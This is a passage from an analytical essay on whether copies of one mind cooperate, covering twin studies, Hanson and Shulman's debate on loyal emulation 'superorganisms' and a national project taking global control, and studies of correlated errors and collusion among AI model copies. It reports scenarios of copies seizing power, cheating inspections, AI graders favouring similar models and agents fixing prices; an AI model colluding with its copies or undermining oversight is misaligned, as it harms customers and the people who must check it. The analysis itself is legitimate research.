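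Some families had been wrong about which kind of twins they had. The 152 identical twins whose families had thought them fraternal averaged 7.86, close to the 8.03 of those whose families had got it right. So the small effect probably doesn't come just from people telling identical twins that they ought to be close. It is still much smaller than a literal reading of Hamilton's rule would suggest, since relatedness doubles between fraternal and identical twins and the average answer rises by only 6%. (A ten-point scale is a crude measure of devotion, and it costs nothing to tell an interviewer that you would die for your sister.)

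In *Cooperation and competition between twins* (Segal and Hershberger, 1999), 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs, aged 10 to 82, played a prisoner's dilemma. Identical twins cooperated more often and more continuously over successive rounds. This is the best direct support for the idea that copies would get on well. But the samples were small, and a player who cheats a twin has to face that twin afterwards, which might matter more to identical twins because they tend to be closer. A singleton would also need much more than higher average cooperation, since a government can't function if a substantial minority of its officials work against it.

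In *Prosocial and self-interested intra-twin pair behavior in monozygotic and dizygotic twins* (2018), 883 twins aged six and a half did a task for their own benefit and then for their twin's. Identical twins worked no harder for each other than fraternal twins did. The amounts of work that two twins did for each other were about as similar in fraternal pairs as in identical ones, which suggests that the children were returning favours rather than responding to how many genes they shared.

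Loh and Elliott (1998), in *Cooperation and competition as a function of zygosity*, gave 31 identical and 24 fraternal pairs of twins in Singapore a game that involved pulling for marbles. When the children had to take turns at winning, the fraternal twins competed more, as expected. When every success rewarded both children, the identical twins were markedly more competitive, fighting over which end of the apparatus each would use, though they had no apparent reason to compete. Loh and Elliott suggest that identical twins may have no settled order of dominance. The result surprised the researchers and comes from only 55 pairs, but it bears closely on copies, because no copy would be older, stronger or more skilled than the others and so someone they could defer to.

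Hanson's remark about twins who fight is therefore fair but incomplete. *Social Support and Strain Across Close Relationships* notes that twins tend to have more intense relationships than other siblings, in both conflict and support. Resemblance alone seems to draw people together, since among twins who grew up apart, identical pairs generally form closer ties when they meet than fraternal pairs do, according to Observatory's *The Science of Twins and the Human Fascination With Them*.

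Twins are an imperfect guide to emulations, because copies would be closer than twins in one way and more distant in another. Twins don't have each other's memories, whereas two new copies of Alice would remember the same childhood, friends and promises. But nearly all twins have known each other since birth, and an emulation with a million copies will never meet most of them.

### How copies grow apart

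Two copies of a person begin to differ as soon as they start to run, because they have different experiences. A copy who audits hospitals for ten years ends up with different skills, friends and grudges from one who audits banks. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson says there may be no easy way to merge such copies into one mind that has everything both have learned. He adds that when parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and that finding and removing the differences could be expensive.

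Employment would divide copies more directly. If two rival banks each employ an Alice, each Alice earns her bonus by beating the other. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson predicts that most emulations would feel secure enough in their clan to put their energy into identifying with a job, a team and a few associates. Newly copied teams would quickly develop their own cultures. In mass labour markets, teammates would start and retire together and mostly socialise with one another, so an Alice would spend her days with people from other clans and feel the loss of a teammate more than that of a distant copy of herself.

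Copies of Alice in different places can also have conflicting interests. A new power station in one city may raise prices for the copies in another. If two cities went to war, both armies would probably include copies of her. Each copy would also answer to the local police.

Differences in speed may divide a clan more than anything else. If a human-speed copy talks for one minute to a copy that runs a thousand times faster, the fast copy experiences nearly 17 hours of listening. Waiting for slow copies to vote would be impractical for fast ones, and Hanson expects these differences to create a class system with the fast at the top.

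Suppose two copies begin with a weight of 0.95 on each other's welfare, and the weight shrinks by 2% with each year of experience apart. It falls below 0.75 during the twelfth year, and from then on each will take the 60. If both run a thousand times faster than humans, they reach that point in a little over four calendar days. Nobody knows the real rate, and the decline may level off because the memories from before the split remain. But whatever the rate per year of experience, the rate per calendar year rises in proportion to running speed.

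Copies that drift in the same way could stay united while moving far from what their original wanted. In a 2008 comment that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky worried about emulations of smart people who seem nice at first and then all slowly go insane in the same way.

A clan could also work to preserve its unity. A passage of *The Age of Em*, quoted in Caplan's Econlib review, suggests that copies who openly disagree would tend to see themselves as different people. Clans might therefore discourage open disagreement and emphasize members' shared early memories and mental style over their recent opinions. This might keep the copies fond of one another, but if they hide their disagreements, the clan will find it harder to learn what each of them knows.

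### The same aims with different information

Hanson also argues that agents with exactly the same values can still coordinate poorly. Suppose two copies of Alice run relief depots in different cities and care only about saving lives. Floods have hit two towns, North and South, and one is in greater danger, but nobody knows which. One depot has boats and the other has fuel, so the copies can save people only if they both go to the same town. Together they will save 100 people in the town in greater danger or 40 in the other.

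Each Alice gets her own report about which town is worse off, and each report has an independent 80% chance of being right.

| How the copies decide | Average number saved |
|---|---|
| Each follows her own report | 66 |
| Both go to North whatever the reports say | 70 |
| One decides from her report and the other obeys | 88 |

If each copy follows her own report, the rescue fails completely whenever the reports conflict, which happens 32% of the time. The copies do slightly better if they ignore the evidence and always go to North. They do best if one gives the order, but that requires a working link between the cities and an understanding about who is in charge. Neither selfishness nor drift causes these failures. The difference of 22 lives between the first and last rows comes from having a way to decide together, which copying doesn't supply.

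Being alike does help copies guess what the others will do without talking. In *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins*, children aged 7 to 13 answered questions alone and then tried to match their partner's answers without conferring. The 53 pairs of identical twins agreed significantly more than the 85 fraternal pairs or the 42 pairs of unrelated siblings of the same age. If the link between the depots failed, two Alices might both think, "I'd go to North, because it comes first in the alphabet." They would then save 70 people on average, 18 fewer than with a working link and an agreed leader.

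### When a copy expects her twin to choose as she does

The strongest argument for cooperation among copies builds on this ability to predict one another. In the game where each Alice can take 60 from the other, one of them might reason, "The other copy has my brain and faces the same choice, so she will find the same arguments convincing. Either we both take and end up with −20 each, or we both refrain and end up with 0, so I should refrain."

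Philosophers call this the twin prisoner's dilemma and disagree about whether the reasoning is sound. Under causal decision theory, Alice should choose the act with the best effects. Her choice has no effect on her copy in another room, so she should take and be 60 better off whatever the copy does. Under evidential decision theory, she should choose the act she would be most pleased to learn she had chosen. If she refrains, that is good evidence that her copy is refraining too. For a forecast, which theory is right matters less than how the original was inclined to reason, because her copies will inherit the habit. If she reasoned causally, her copies would take from one another every time, even though they could predict one another perfectly.

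For evidential reasoners, the conclusion depends on how likely the copies are to match. Let p be the probability that the other copy makes the same choice, whichever choice that is. For a copy who cares only about herself,

refraining is worth p × 0 + (1 − p) × (−80) = 80p − 80

taking is worth p × (−20) + (1 − p) × 60 = 60 − 80p

Refraining is better if p is above 0.875. New copies would easily meet that threshold, but copies with years of separate experience might not. Concern for the other copy lowers the threshold. If each copy gives the other's welfare a weight of 0.5, which is too little by itself to make her refrain, p only has to exceed 0.7.

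Real twins may be near that lower figure. Scientific American's *Fair Play in the Genes* describes an experiment in which 324 pairs of twins played the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. An identical twin's choices helped predict the other's, but a fraternal twin's did not, and genes may account for at least 40% of the variation. If twins' answers to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question had a correlation of 0.4, they would match 70% of the time. The answers of copies with the same memories should match more often than that, at least for some years.

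However, Alice needs to know how reliably she can predict her copy's decision from her own, and this could be less reliable than their overall rate of agreement would imply. She may already know that both of them are tempted, and then her final choice is further evidence only if the copy works through the problem in much the same way.

The argument also works only if the copies are in matching positions. A fast copy may be able to wait and see what a slow one does. If the slow one refrains, the fast copy's own choice is no longer evidence about the slow copy's choice, and she can take 60 for certain. In the original example only one copy has the chance to steal, so there is no matching choice to reason about. Sometimes the copies need to do different things. If two Alices want the same job and each would rather withdraw than fight over it, reasoning alike may lead both to apply or both to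 withdraw. They could toss a coin, but the loser would have to accept the result.

Large clans also have more trouble keeping agreements. Suppose 1,000 copies agree not to work for less than a certain wage, and each has an independent 99.9% chance of keeping her word. The chance that all of them do is only 37%. In most cartels one defector does little harm, because she can serve only a few customers. But if one Alice will work for less and consents to copying, employers can run more copies of her until they fill every job.

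Agreement before copying would solve some of these problems. If Alice doesn't know whether she will become the thief or the victim, she has an even chance of gaining 60 or losing 80. She would lose 10 on average from theft, so she has good reason to accept a rule against it. Hanson notes that emulations can agree to the terms of their lives before they are copied, including what resources each copy starts with and when it must end. The copy who becomes the thief might still regret the bargain, so somebody has to enforce it. Hanson expects ordinary property and contract law to do this, since emulations need it anyway for protection from other clans and applying it within a clan would cost little more. In that case, the clan's members would cooperate because a city's courts could punish them, much as unrelated people do now.

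In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects emulations to trust their clans, the groups of copies made from one person, more than we trust our families or identical twins trust each other. His clans borrow money and accept legal liability as units, and competition selects for personalities that are good at governing copies of themselves. Power could still be divided among many clans. Hanson expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate politics in firms and cities, and clans would need allies only if they couldn't get their way alone.

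## How copies could be made to act as one

Copies of an ordinary person would soon have different jobs, friends and enemies, and their common past would not oblige them to cooperate. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman argues that a determined project could get round this by choosing originals for their loyalty as well as their talent, testing the copies, and replacing each one before it had time to change. The copies would then form a self-sacrificing group, which he calls a superorganism. If this works, a world whose copies came from few originals could easily end up with few controllers.

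### Originals who accept deletion

Shulman's method needs people who can accept that the copy doing today's work will be deleted tonight. He thinks such people already exist. Some believe that survival means the continuation of one's memories and character, so for them, deleting a copy and starting another from last night's file may be no worse than waking up after a party with no memory of it. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, philosophers considered a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought that the traveller dies. He concedes that the question is about a person's successors, not copies who exist side by side.

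Others may regard deletion as death but accept it for a cause. Shulman suggests that a soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times, if other copies could take up her projects and commitments.

Even an original who cares only about her own future has a reason to make her copies care about one another. Suppose she has two copies. Both will be her successors, so if one gains less by stealing than the other loses, the original's plans suffer. If training could make each copy value the other as much as herself, neither would want to steal, and nobody would have to enforce a rule against it. Shulman expects clans to experiment to find such training.

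In *Shulman On Superorgs*, his reply of October 2011, Hanson argues that because genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped human minds to fit into loyal teams, making them more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. This is a fair warning, but human evolution involved hardly any clones, so there may still be easy ways to improve how people treat their own copies.

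Choosing people to copy for their loyalty also shrinks the pool of candidates. In the 2008 exchange that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Shulman suggested that the head of a firm might copy close friends and relatives, but that group would rarely include the world's best engineer.

### Testing and replacing copies

Every copy made from a saved emulation starts with the same motives. A project could therefore put thousands of copies through psychological tests and staged temptations, inspect their software directly, and then run fresh copies that had no memory of the tests. An employer can't do this with a human, who would remember earlier tests and might recognise a new one.

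If 1,000 copies face a staged bribe and none takes it, the project can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of copies would take it in the same circumstances. A million trials without a failure would lower that limit to three in a million. At that rate, 1,000 copies who agreed on a minimum wage would all keep their word at least 99.7% of the time, compared with 37% if each were 99.9% reliable. But these figures apply only to the temptation in the test. A real briber might have an argument that no tester had thought of, and if it persuaded one copy, it would probably persuade them all.

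Experience could also change a copy's values after the tests. Shulman proposes that the members of a superorganism agree to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by a fresh copy of the tested file. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon, speaking about joint work with Shulman, says a person might use the same method on herself, rebooting from disk if she feels a bit different after a while. Salamon adds that Big Brother could use it to keep a person's goals in a particular arrangement.

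Hanson thinks Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small file, which a large system could copy into all its parts using almost no resources. In *Shulman On Superorgs* he replies that nobody knows whether the values of a large mind can be separated from the rest of it. Resetting the whole mind avoids this problem because it restores the values along with everything else, but it also erases whatever the copy has learned.

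### What resetting costs

A worker who becomes 1% more productive each month produces about 1.82 times as much after 60 months (1.01^60) as she did at the start. If her employer resets her every month, she begins the sixty-first month only as productive as she was in the first.

A project could recover much of the loss by letting one trainee keep learning. Once a year, it would test her, save her state, and replace the whole workforce with copies of her.

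| Policy | Output per worker at the end of five years |
|---|---|
| Never reset | 1.82 |
| Reset every month to the original file | 1.00 |
| Reset every month to a file that the trainee updates each year | 1.61 |

(Output at the start is 1. In the last row, the workers are in their fifth year and about to receive the next update.)

Workers who are never reset would produce only about 6% more, on average, than workers who receive yearly updates. If yearly updates have no other drawbacks, this is a small loss of output in exchange for loyalty.

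A single trained file probably isn't enough, because a firm needs more than one kind of worker. Copies who specialise in different tasks may be hard to merge again, and Hanson points out that the version that does best on the average task may be much worse at each task than the specialist. A firm with a thousand kinds of job might therefore need a thousand trainees and a thousand files. After a few years the trainees would have had very different lives, so the firm would have to check that they were still loyal to the same thing.

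How often a project needs to reset its workers depends on how fast they drift. The copies in the earlier example drifted far enough apart to steal from each other in their twelfth year. Resetting them every ten years would prevent the theft and still let each copy become 3.3 times as productive before it was reset. Monthly resets make more sense where even a small chance of disloyalty is intolerable, for example among the guards of a weapons store. Guards also have less to learn than researchers, so Hanson's objection is much stronger against a superorganism that has to invent things than against one that only has to keep order.

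### Work at the peak

For some jobs, forgetting is an advantage. People work much worse when tired, distracted or bored, and not at all while asleep. A firm could save an emulation at her best, start a copy from that state whenever a short job came in, and delete the copy when the job was done. If the job required preparation, she could study first, and the firm could then save her again and divide the work among many copies. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on any task that takes less than about an hour.

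If an emulation who always worked at her peak produced only twice as much as an ordinary worker, that worker would need almost six years to catch up by improving 1% a month. At a thousand times human speed, this would take about two days.

Deletion also makes it practical to experiment with education. A clan could teach millions of copies in different ways, test them, keep the best as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest to free their computers for another round. It could do the same with changes to the emulation software that imitate drugs, surgery or different genes. Shulman expects most of these changes to leave their subjects impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make them more productive. Some discoveries would work only for the person they were tested on. Rivals couldn't use those, so a clan that found many would pull steadily ahead.

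Hanson replies that property, trade and contracts made before copying would secure most of these gains without any special devotion. He notes that farmers have long faced starvation if their land didn't yield enough. There would be some selection for people who accept such terms peacefully, but much less than it would take to produce devotion to a superorganism.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom points out that the advantage of employing workers who willingly delete themselves depends heavily on the law. If the law forbids deleting an emulation against her will, a firm whose workers want to live must keep paying for them after they become obsolete, while a firm whose workers delete themselves avoids that cost. If the law allows involuntary deletion, the advantage is smaller, but the firm still saves the expense of overcoming resistance. Bostrom also expects devoted workers to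 avoid office politics and need less supervision. It is much harder to write a contract that prevents office politics than one that specifies when a job ends.

### Secrets and restraint

The clan that pays for this experimentation must get its money back, which it can't do if unlimited copying drives down wages. Patents and copyrights might help. But Shulman expects emulations to be more tempting to pirate than any program today, because emulated labour would be a much larger share of business spending.

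A superorganism could avoid relying on the courts. Its members would want the clan to profit, so they would not make too many copies. This would solve the problem of one Alice breaking the cartel.

People who share an organisation's purpose are also better at keeping its secrets. In a comment reprinted by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Shulman cited the Manhattan Project as evidence. He wrote that the Americans struggled to keep the bomb secret from the Soviet Union because many of the nuclear scientists supported communism, but had more success against the Nazis. On this account, a project staffed by tested copies would have fewer leaks because it would have fewer divided loyalties. A thief could still steal the file itself, and might run the stolen copy for as long as it took to break her loyalty.

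Hanson's answer is again property and contract law, which emulations would need anyway. He is probably right wherever a court has jurisdiction over everyone involved. Rival governments usually have no such court, and loyalty would be hardest to replace between them.

### A war that kills nine-tenths of the winners

Shulman imagines two powers, one made up of superorganisms and the other of individuals who care about themselves. Each can destroy the other completely by striking first, but retaliation will kill 90% of the attacker's population. A self-concerned individual would therefore face a 90% chance of death if their side struck first. Shulman argues that for superorganisms the loss is no worse than the deletion and replacement that happen every day, because they can use the spoils of war to build new hardware and refill it with copies. A threat that deters most governments would therefore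 hardly deter them. Recovering from a 90% loss takes about 3.3 doublings, or ten weeks if the population doubles every three weeks.

Hanson, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, accepts that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, but says it is far less obvious how much of that coordination depends on shared values. Armies have always used pay, training and punishment to get frightened people to fight.

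Bostrom gives a different reason why deterrence might fail, which is that any digital mind can keep a backup. If an attacker could restore its dead from files, losing nine-tenths of its population would hardly matter, even if all of them wanted very much to live. Superorganisms would then be little more willing to risk death than other emulations with good backups. The victims could have backups too, perhaps hidden in a third country.

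The example also depends on there being only two powers. If there were three of equal size, an attacker that destroyed one and lost 90% of its own people would then face a neighbour ten times as large. Willingness to take enormous losses doesn't help much unless the attacker can defeat all its rivals at once or recover before the others act.

### The national project

Shulman had already described how one group might defeat everybody at once. In his 2008 scenario, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, a leading nation has a large fraction of the world's computers on its territory. It develops emulation through something like the Manhattan Project. It scans only a few people, selected for intelligence, expertise and loyalty, and tests some of their copies to destruction. It then fills its server farms with copies running at various speeds.

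Many of these copies take control of military robots and automated vehicles, while others watch the human population. The state is now safe from rebellion, and a foreign attack would mean nuclear war, as it would today. Other copies work on improving emulation. They learn at high speed, split up to apply what they have learned, and return regularly to saved states. Earlier versions check how each new skill or modification has affected the copies' values. After billions of person-years of research, the copies build new infrastructure within days and extend their control to the rest of the planet. Shulman calls the result a global singleton with the values of the national project.

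A private group could try something similar. Shulman described a cartel of copies that he expected to have "an utterly unprecedented combination of cohesion and scale". The cartel would use its wealth to lobby and make deals with governments around the world. It could hire humans for physical work and have them wear cameras, microphones and, where coercion was needed, bombs that it could set off remotely.

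Salamon explains why a short lead might be enough. If a project had a four-year lead, as the United States had with the nuclear bomb, and its emulations ran a thousand times faster than humans, it could do 4,000 years of thinking in that time. She was interested in using the time to make advanced AI safe, but a government could equally use it to develop weapons. She also thought that moral objections might prevent anyone from managing copies so strictly. Such objections seem more likely to succeed in a country where voters and courts could find out what the project was doing.

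Hanson said he could imagine how an economically powerful Stalin might run such a project, and proposed that everyone agree to avoid it. Shulman replied that social democrats, libertarians or utilitarians might run it the same way if they feared what would happen without it. He also asked why, if such a project could succeed, anyone should give it less than a 1% chance. Hoping that nobody will try it is a poor reason for confidence, since several governments could.

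Shulman also argued that Hanson's own forecast assumes the necessary control. Hanson expects clans to lose their jobs whenever better-trained emulations appear, and then to lose the hardware they run on. Shulman imagined millions of copies of one programmer on a company's server farm when a new programming language makes their skills obsolete. If they fought for their lives, other clans who feared the same fate might join them, and the owners would lose everything. If the owners could get whole clans to give up their hardware without a fight, a government could use the same methods to create a singleton.

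Hanson answered that people with ordinary personalities have accepted mass death in many poor societies, most of which were not totalitarian. Owners could also fit hardware with devices that disable it when repossession is due, or introduce new versions of a worker slowly so that the old ones don't all become obsolete on the same day. They could keep copies that will soon be obsolete away from one another, and train a clan in several trades so that its members never all face extinction at once. The owners who switch off the machines could perhaps be other copies of the same mind.

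Most of these precautions work by keeping copies from organising. A thousand employers could each use them to control their own workers without uniting the clan, so Shulman's conclusion doesn't follow as directly as he suggests. It follows much more easily if one government owns all the hardware, because that government can then give every copy the same orders and keep any of them from joining a revolt.

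### Does loyalty weaken as groups grow?

Hanson's most general objection comes from history. According to *Shulman On Superorgs*, both species and human organisations tend to achieve much more shared purpose on a small scale than on a large one. Values are more integrated in one animal's brain than in its family or species, and in a team or firm than in a nation or the world. He argues that if sharing values became easier, groups that share them should become somewhat larger than they are now, but there is no reason to expect a jump to the size of a civilisation.

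This pattern may not apply to copying. A human group grows by adding people who differ from those already in it, and its children grow up with ideas of their own. When a project starts copies from the same saved file, the millionth starts out as similar to the first as the second did. Growth alone therefore needn't dilute a clan's values, but specialization probably would, because a clan large enough to run the world would need judges, chemists and farmers, and their work would change them in different ways.

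Hanson concedes part of the case in a note he added to his post. He expects it to be efficient to staff some range of tasks entirely with copies of one intensely trained emulation. These copies would naturally find it easier to share values, so they could coordinate "a bit better". But he sees no particular reason to expect much more coordination on larger scales.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says the essential property of a superorganism is that all its members are fully committed to a common goal, whether or not they are copies of one original. Someone who can reliably give digital minds a goal could build a superorganism from a hundred different originals, which would give it a wider range of talent. If all the members were copies of one original, some could still train as accountants and others as electrical engineers, but they would all have the same natural strengths and weaknesses.

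If Bostrom is right, copying is mainly an easy way to get many minds with the same goal before anyone knows how to design a mind's goals. Lineage would then matter most in the early years of emulation, and less as people learned to shape motives directly. He thinks either method could remove some of the difficulties that now limit the size of firms and nations. But even with perfectly loyal staff, a head office has to find out what customers in a distant city want, and then choose between their needs and those of customers elsewhere. As with the two relief depots, people who want the same thing can still fail badly for lack of information and an agreed leader.

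### A larger firm and a world government

A superorganism could become the largest firm in history without governing anybody else. Suppose it does all the world's auditing because its workers are 5% more productive than their rivals. It would still have to buy electricity and obey the local police, and it would lose its customers if someone better appeared. The market argument in Shulman's paper also favours superorganisms in general rather than any particular one. If ten clans with different aims each did a tenth of the world's work, lineage would be highly concentrated, but the clans would still be rivals.

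A world government has to make outsiders obey, and the main way Shulman thinks one could form is through competition between countries. Suppose one country allows superorganisms and its economy doubles every three weeks, while a country with an equally large economy forbids them and doubles every four. After a year the first economy is 20 times as large as the second, and the first country may be able to disarm the other. Other governments would foresee this, and Shulman expects that some would drop their own restrictions. If the slower country did so after three months, the faster country's economy would be only 2.1 times as large. The slower country's superorganisms would then be copies of its own citizens and share its aims.

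A later breakthrough could reopen the gap between rivals. Bostrom suggests that emulations might invent a self-improving AI, and that a power only a few days ahead could then suddenly gain a decisive strategic advantage, unless leaks between rivals had sped up as much as research.

Superorganisms might also join together by treaty to avoid unrestrained competition, which could force each one to adopt risky changes to its members' minds or lose its place in the market. Such competition could also lead to a wasteful race to colonise space. Bostrom mentions a model of Hanson's that predicts this race in the absence of a singleton.

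Governments usually resist such treaties because they don't want foreign inspectors to learn their secrets. Shulman proposes a joint inspection team with copies from every clan in the coalition. The team would run inside an open-source program that protects its members from tampering, and all of them would see the same evidence. Each member could raise the alarm independently, but only in short public messages, which would leave little room for coded information. Regular resets would erase what the inspectors had learned, so a country could admit them without revealing its defences to its rivals.

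Bostrom describes a way to cheat on inspections that rely on questioning officials. A leader could order subordinates to build a forbidden weapon and hide it from her, and then have her memory of the order erased, so that she would pass any lie detector test. Inspectors who could examine everyone would have a better chance of finding the weapon, but the clans would have to let the inspectors in before anyone had set up such a scheme.

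A singleton formed in this way would unite several lineages under one controller, rather than grow from a single lineage. If ten equal clans made a binding treaty, the effective number of originals would be ten, but there would be only one controller. Loyalty within each clan would make its promises more believable, and the treaty would bind the clans to act together.

A single clan could rule the world by Shulman's method only if its saved copies stayed loyal in untested situations. The clan would also have to remain inventive enough, despite its resets, to keep ahead of less united rivals, and have enough weapons and computers to use its lead before other governments built their own superorganisms. Somebody would have to decide which version of the original to save. Unless the copies had some say in the choice, that person would control the clan, because she could replace every official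 and soldier in it with a version who agreed with her.

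## What copies of one AI model show

Nobody has copied a human mind, but AI companies already run many copies of their trained models. One copy may be drafting a lawsuit while another drafts the defence. These copies start out more alike than two emulations of the same person who have spent even a day apart, so if a common origin were enough to make minds act together, we should see these copies doing so.

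### Weights, instances and descendants

To serve a customer, a company loads a model's weights onto chips and gives the model a context, which is the instructions, documents and earlier messages it works from. Each run is called an instance. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so two instances of one model differ only in their contexts and the software around them.

Developers can also make new models from old ones. In fine-tuning, they train an existing model further on new examples, which adjusts its weights but usually leaves most of its abilities in place. In distillation, they train one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The student gets none of the teacher's weights, may have a different size or design, and may learn from several teachers as well as from human writing. A distilled model is more like the language model trained on a woman's diary than like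 an emulation of her.

The number of originals depends on what counts as descent. Suppose a company trains model X, fine-tunes it to make Y, and trains Z on Y's answers, which is called distillation. If each model runs a third of all instances, the effective number of originals is 1 if fine-tuning and distillation both count as descent, 1.8 if only fine-tuning does, and 3 if neither does. Fine-tuning has a stronger claim to count as descent than distillation, because Y is an altered copy of X, while Z contains no part of X or Y.

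Related models can make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Two related Llama models from Meta gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. But the figure was 99.9% for a Google model and one from the company Writer, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement of a direct link between those two. A buyer who wants independent answers from two models therefore can't always tell from their labels whether she is getting them.

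### One lineage under one controller or many

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Anthropic can also change which model a customer is talking to. Its *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* explains that when separate AI systems detect possible misuse, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over the conversation and keeps it.

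A developer that keeps its weights private can also retrain or withdraw a model for everyone, as Anthropic did in June 2026. This locality of control comes from holding the weights and running the servers, not from the instances' common origin. If Anthropic ran a thousand unrelated models, it could withdraw them all just as easily.

Customers have some control too. If 1,000 firms rent the same model equally, there are 1,000 effective controllers of what the instances work on each day, but only one controller of whether the model runs. If the developer publishes the weights, each firm can also fine-tune its own copy and remove the safeguards. There are then 1,000 effective controllers of both decisions, although lineage is as concentrated as before.

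Models with a common parent still tend to resemble one another after they spread to different groups. Kim and colleagues also studied 349 models from a leaderboard for open models, many of them modified by different groups. On average, two models gave the same answer to 42% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with the 13% expected from random guessing. Sharing a base architecture, which often but not always means sharing a parent, raised the figure by about 8 percentage points.

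Classifying by control may be more useful to people who manage such systems. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) has a separate chapter on "agents under singular governance".

### Unrelated models that think alike

Instances of one model often give similar answers, but so do models from different companies. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times each. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar the lists were, with 1 as the highest possible score. For 79% of the requests, a model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, so coming from the same model seems to have made answers only slightly more similar.

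These scores partly reflect the topic and format that any two answers to one request share. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. Neither team measured how similar answers from a group of humans would be.

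Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models from three companies for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 617 answers that settled on one metaphor, 85% compared time to a river. Taking the inverse of the sum of squared shares gives an effective number of 1.3 to 1.4 metaphors, fewer than the number of companies. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and changing the wording of the request reliably produced more variety.

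Evidence from mistakes is more convincing, because there are many ways to be wrong. In the set of 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. This rate was about 2 percentage points higher when both models came from the same company, and more than 5 points higher when either model was one standard deviation more accurate.

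Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Their measure of similarity is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracies would show. They compared each model only with models from other developers, so that fine-tuning within a company couldn't explain the result, and mistakes still became more alike as ability rose. Nobody has established why. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share sources of data or train on text that other models wrote.

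Models also tend to give higher marks to similar models. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the smaller Qwen scored 41% and the Llama 51%. Shared mistakes could explain this without any loyalty, because a grader that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the mistake as correct.

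Separate controllers can therefore reach the same decision without consulting one another. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, around 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently. Counting controllers would give 20, which overstates how many independent judgements the applicants received.

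### Copies that meet as strangers or rivals

Agents that think alike do not necessarily cooperate. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* distinguishes between miscoordination, in which agents with shared goals fail to cooperate; conflict over different goals; and collusion, in which agents cooperate in ways that harm others. Experiments with copies of one model have produced all three.

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, used a game in which each player receives 10 points a round for 20 rounds and can put some or all of them in a shared pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and divide it equally. With two players, each point a player contributes returns 0.8 to that player, so a selfish player who takes the other's choice as given should contribute nothing. But both players get 16 points a round if they contribute everything, compared with 10 if they contribute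 nothing. A player who expects an exact copy to match its choice should therefore contribute everything, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma.

Long and Teplica told models either that they were playing "another AI agent" or that they were playing themselves. In both cases, GPT-4o actually played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The table shows how much more or less each model contributed per round when told it was playing itself.

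| Model | Both told to put the group first | Both told to be selfish | Group first, reworded | Selfish, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

In the first version, selfish models became more generous towards a supposed copy, as the matching argument implies they should, but models that were meant to be generous became less so. In the reworded version, Long and Teplica no longer reminded the models whom they were playing or asked for their reasons, and most of the effect disappeared.

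Four real copies of each model then played together. When told to put the group first, Sonnet 4 copies contributed up to 2.5 points more if they knew about the others. When told to be selfish, Qwen3 copies with that knowledge contributed up to 2.5 points more, but Llama 4 copies contributed significantly less. This disposition depends so much on the model and the wording that it is a poor basis for a clan. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so their successors may behave differently.

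More recent models are very predictable to one another, which doesn't always help them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that copies that could talk to each other in a repeated prisoner's dilemma all settled on the same strategy, then defected at the same moment. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started work together gave their separate versions of a program the same name. When agents shared a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs, they all tried to get in first by asking constantly. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. Two copies of Alice who both applied for one job would have much the same problem.

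Copies can also form the cartels that Shulman expected. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, each with instructions to maximise its own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and matched prices to the penny by watching the public listings when they didn't. But every seller profited, so unrelated models might well have done the same.

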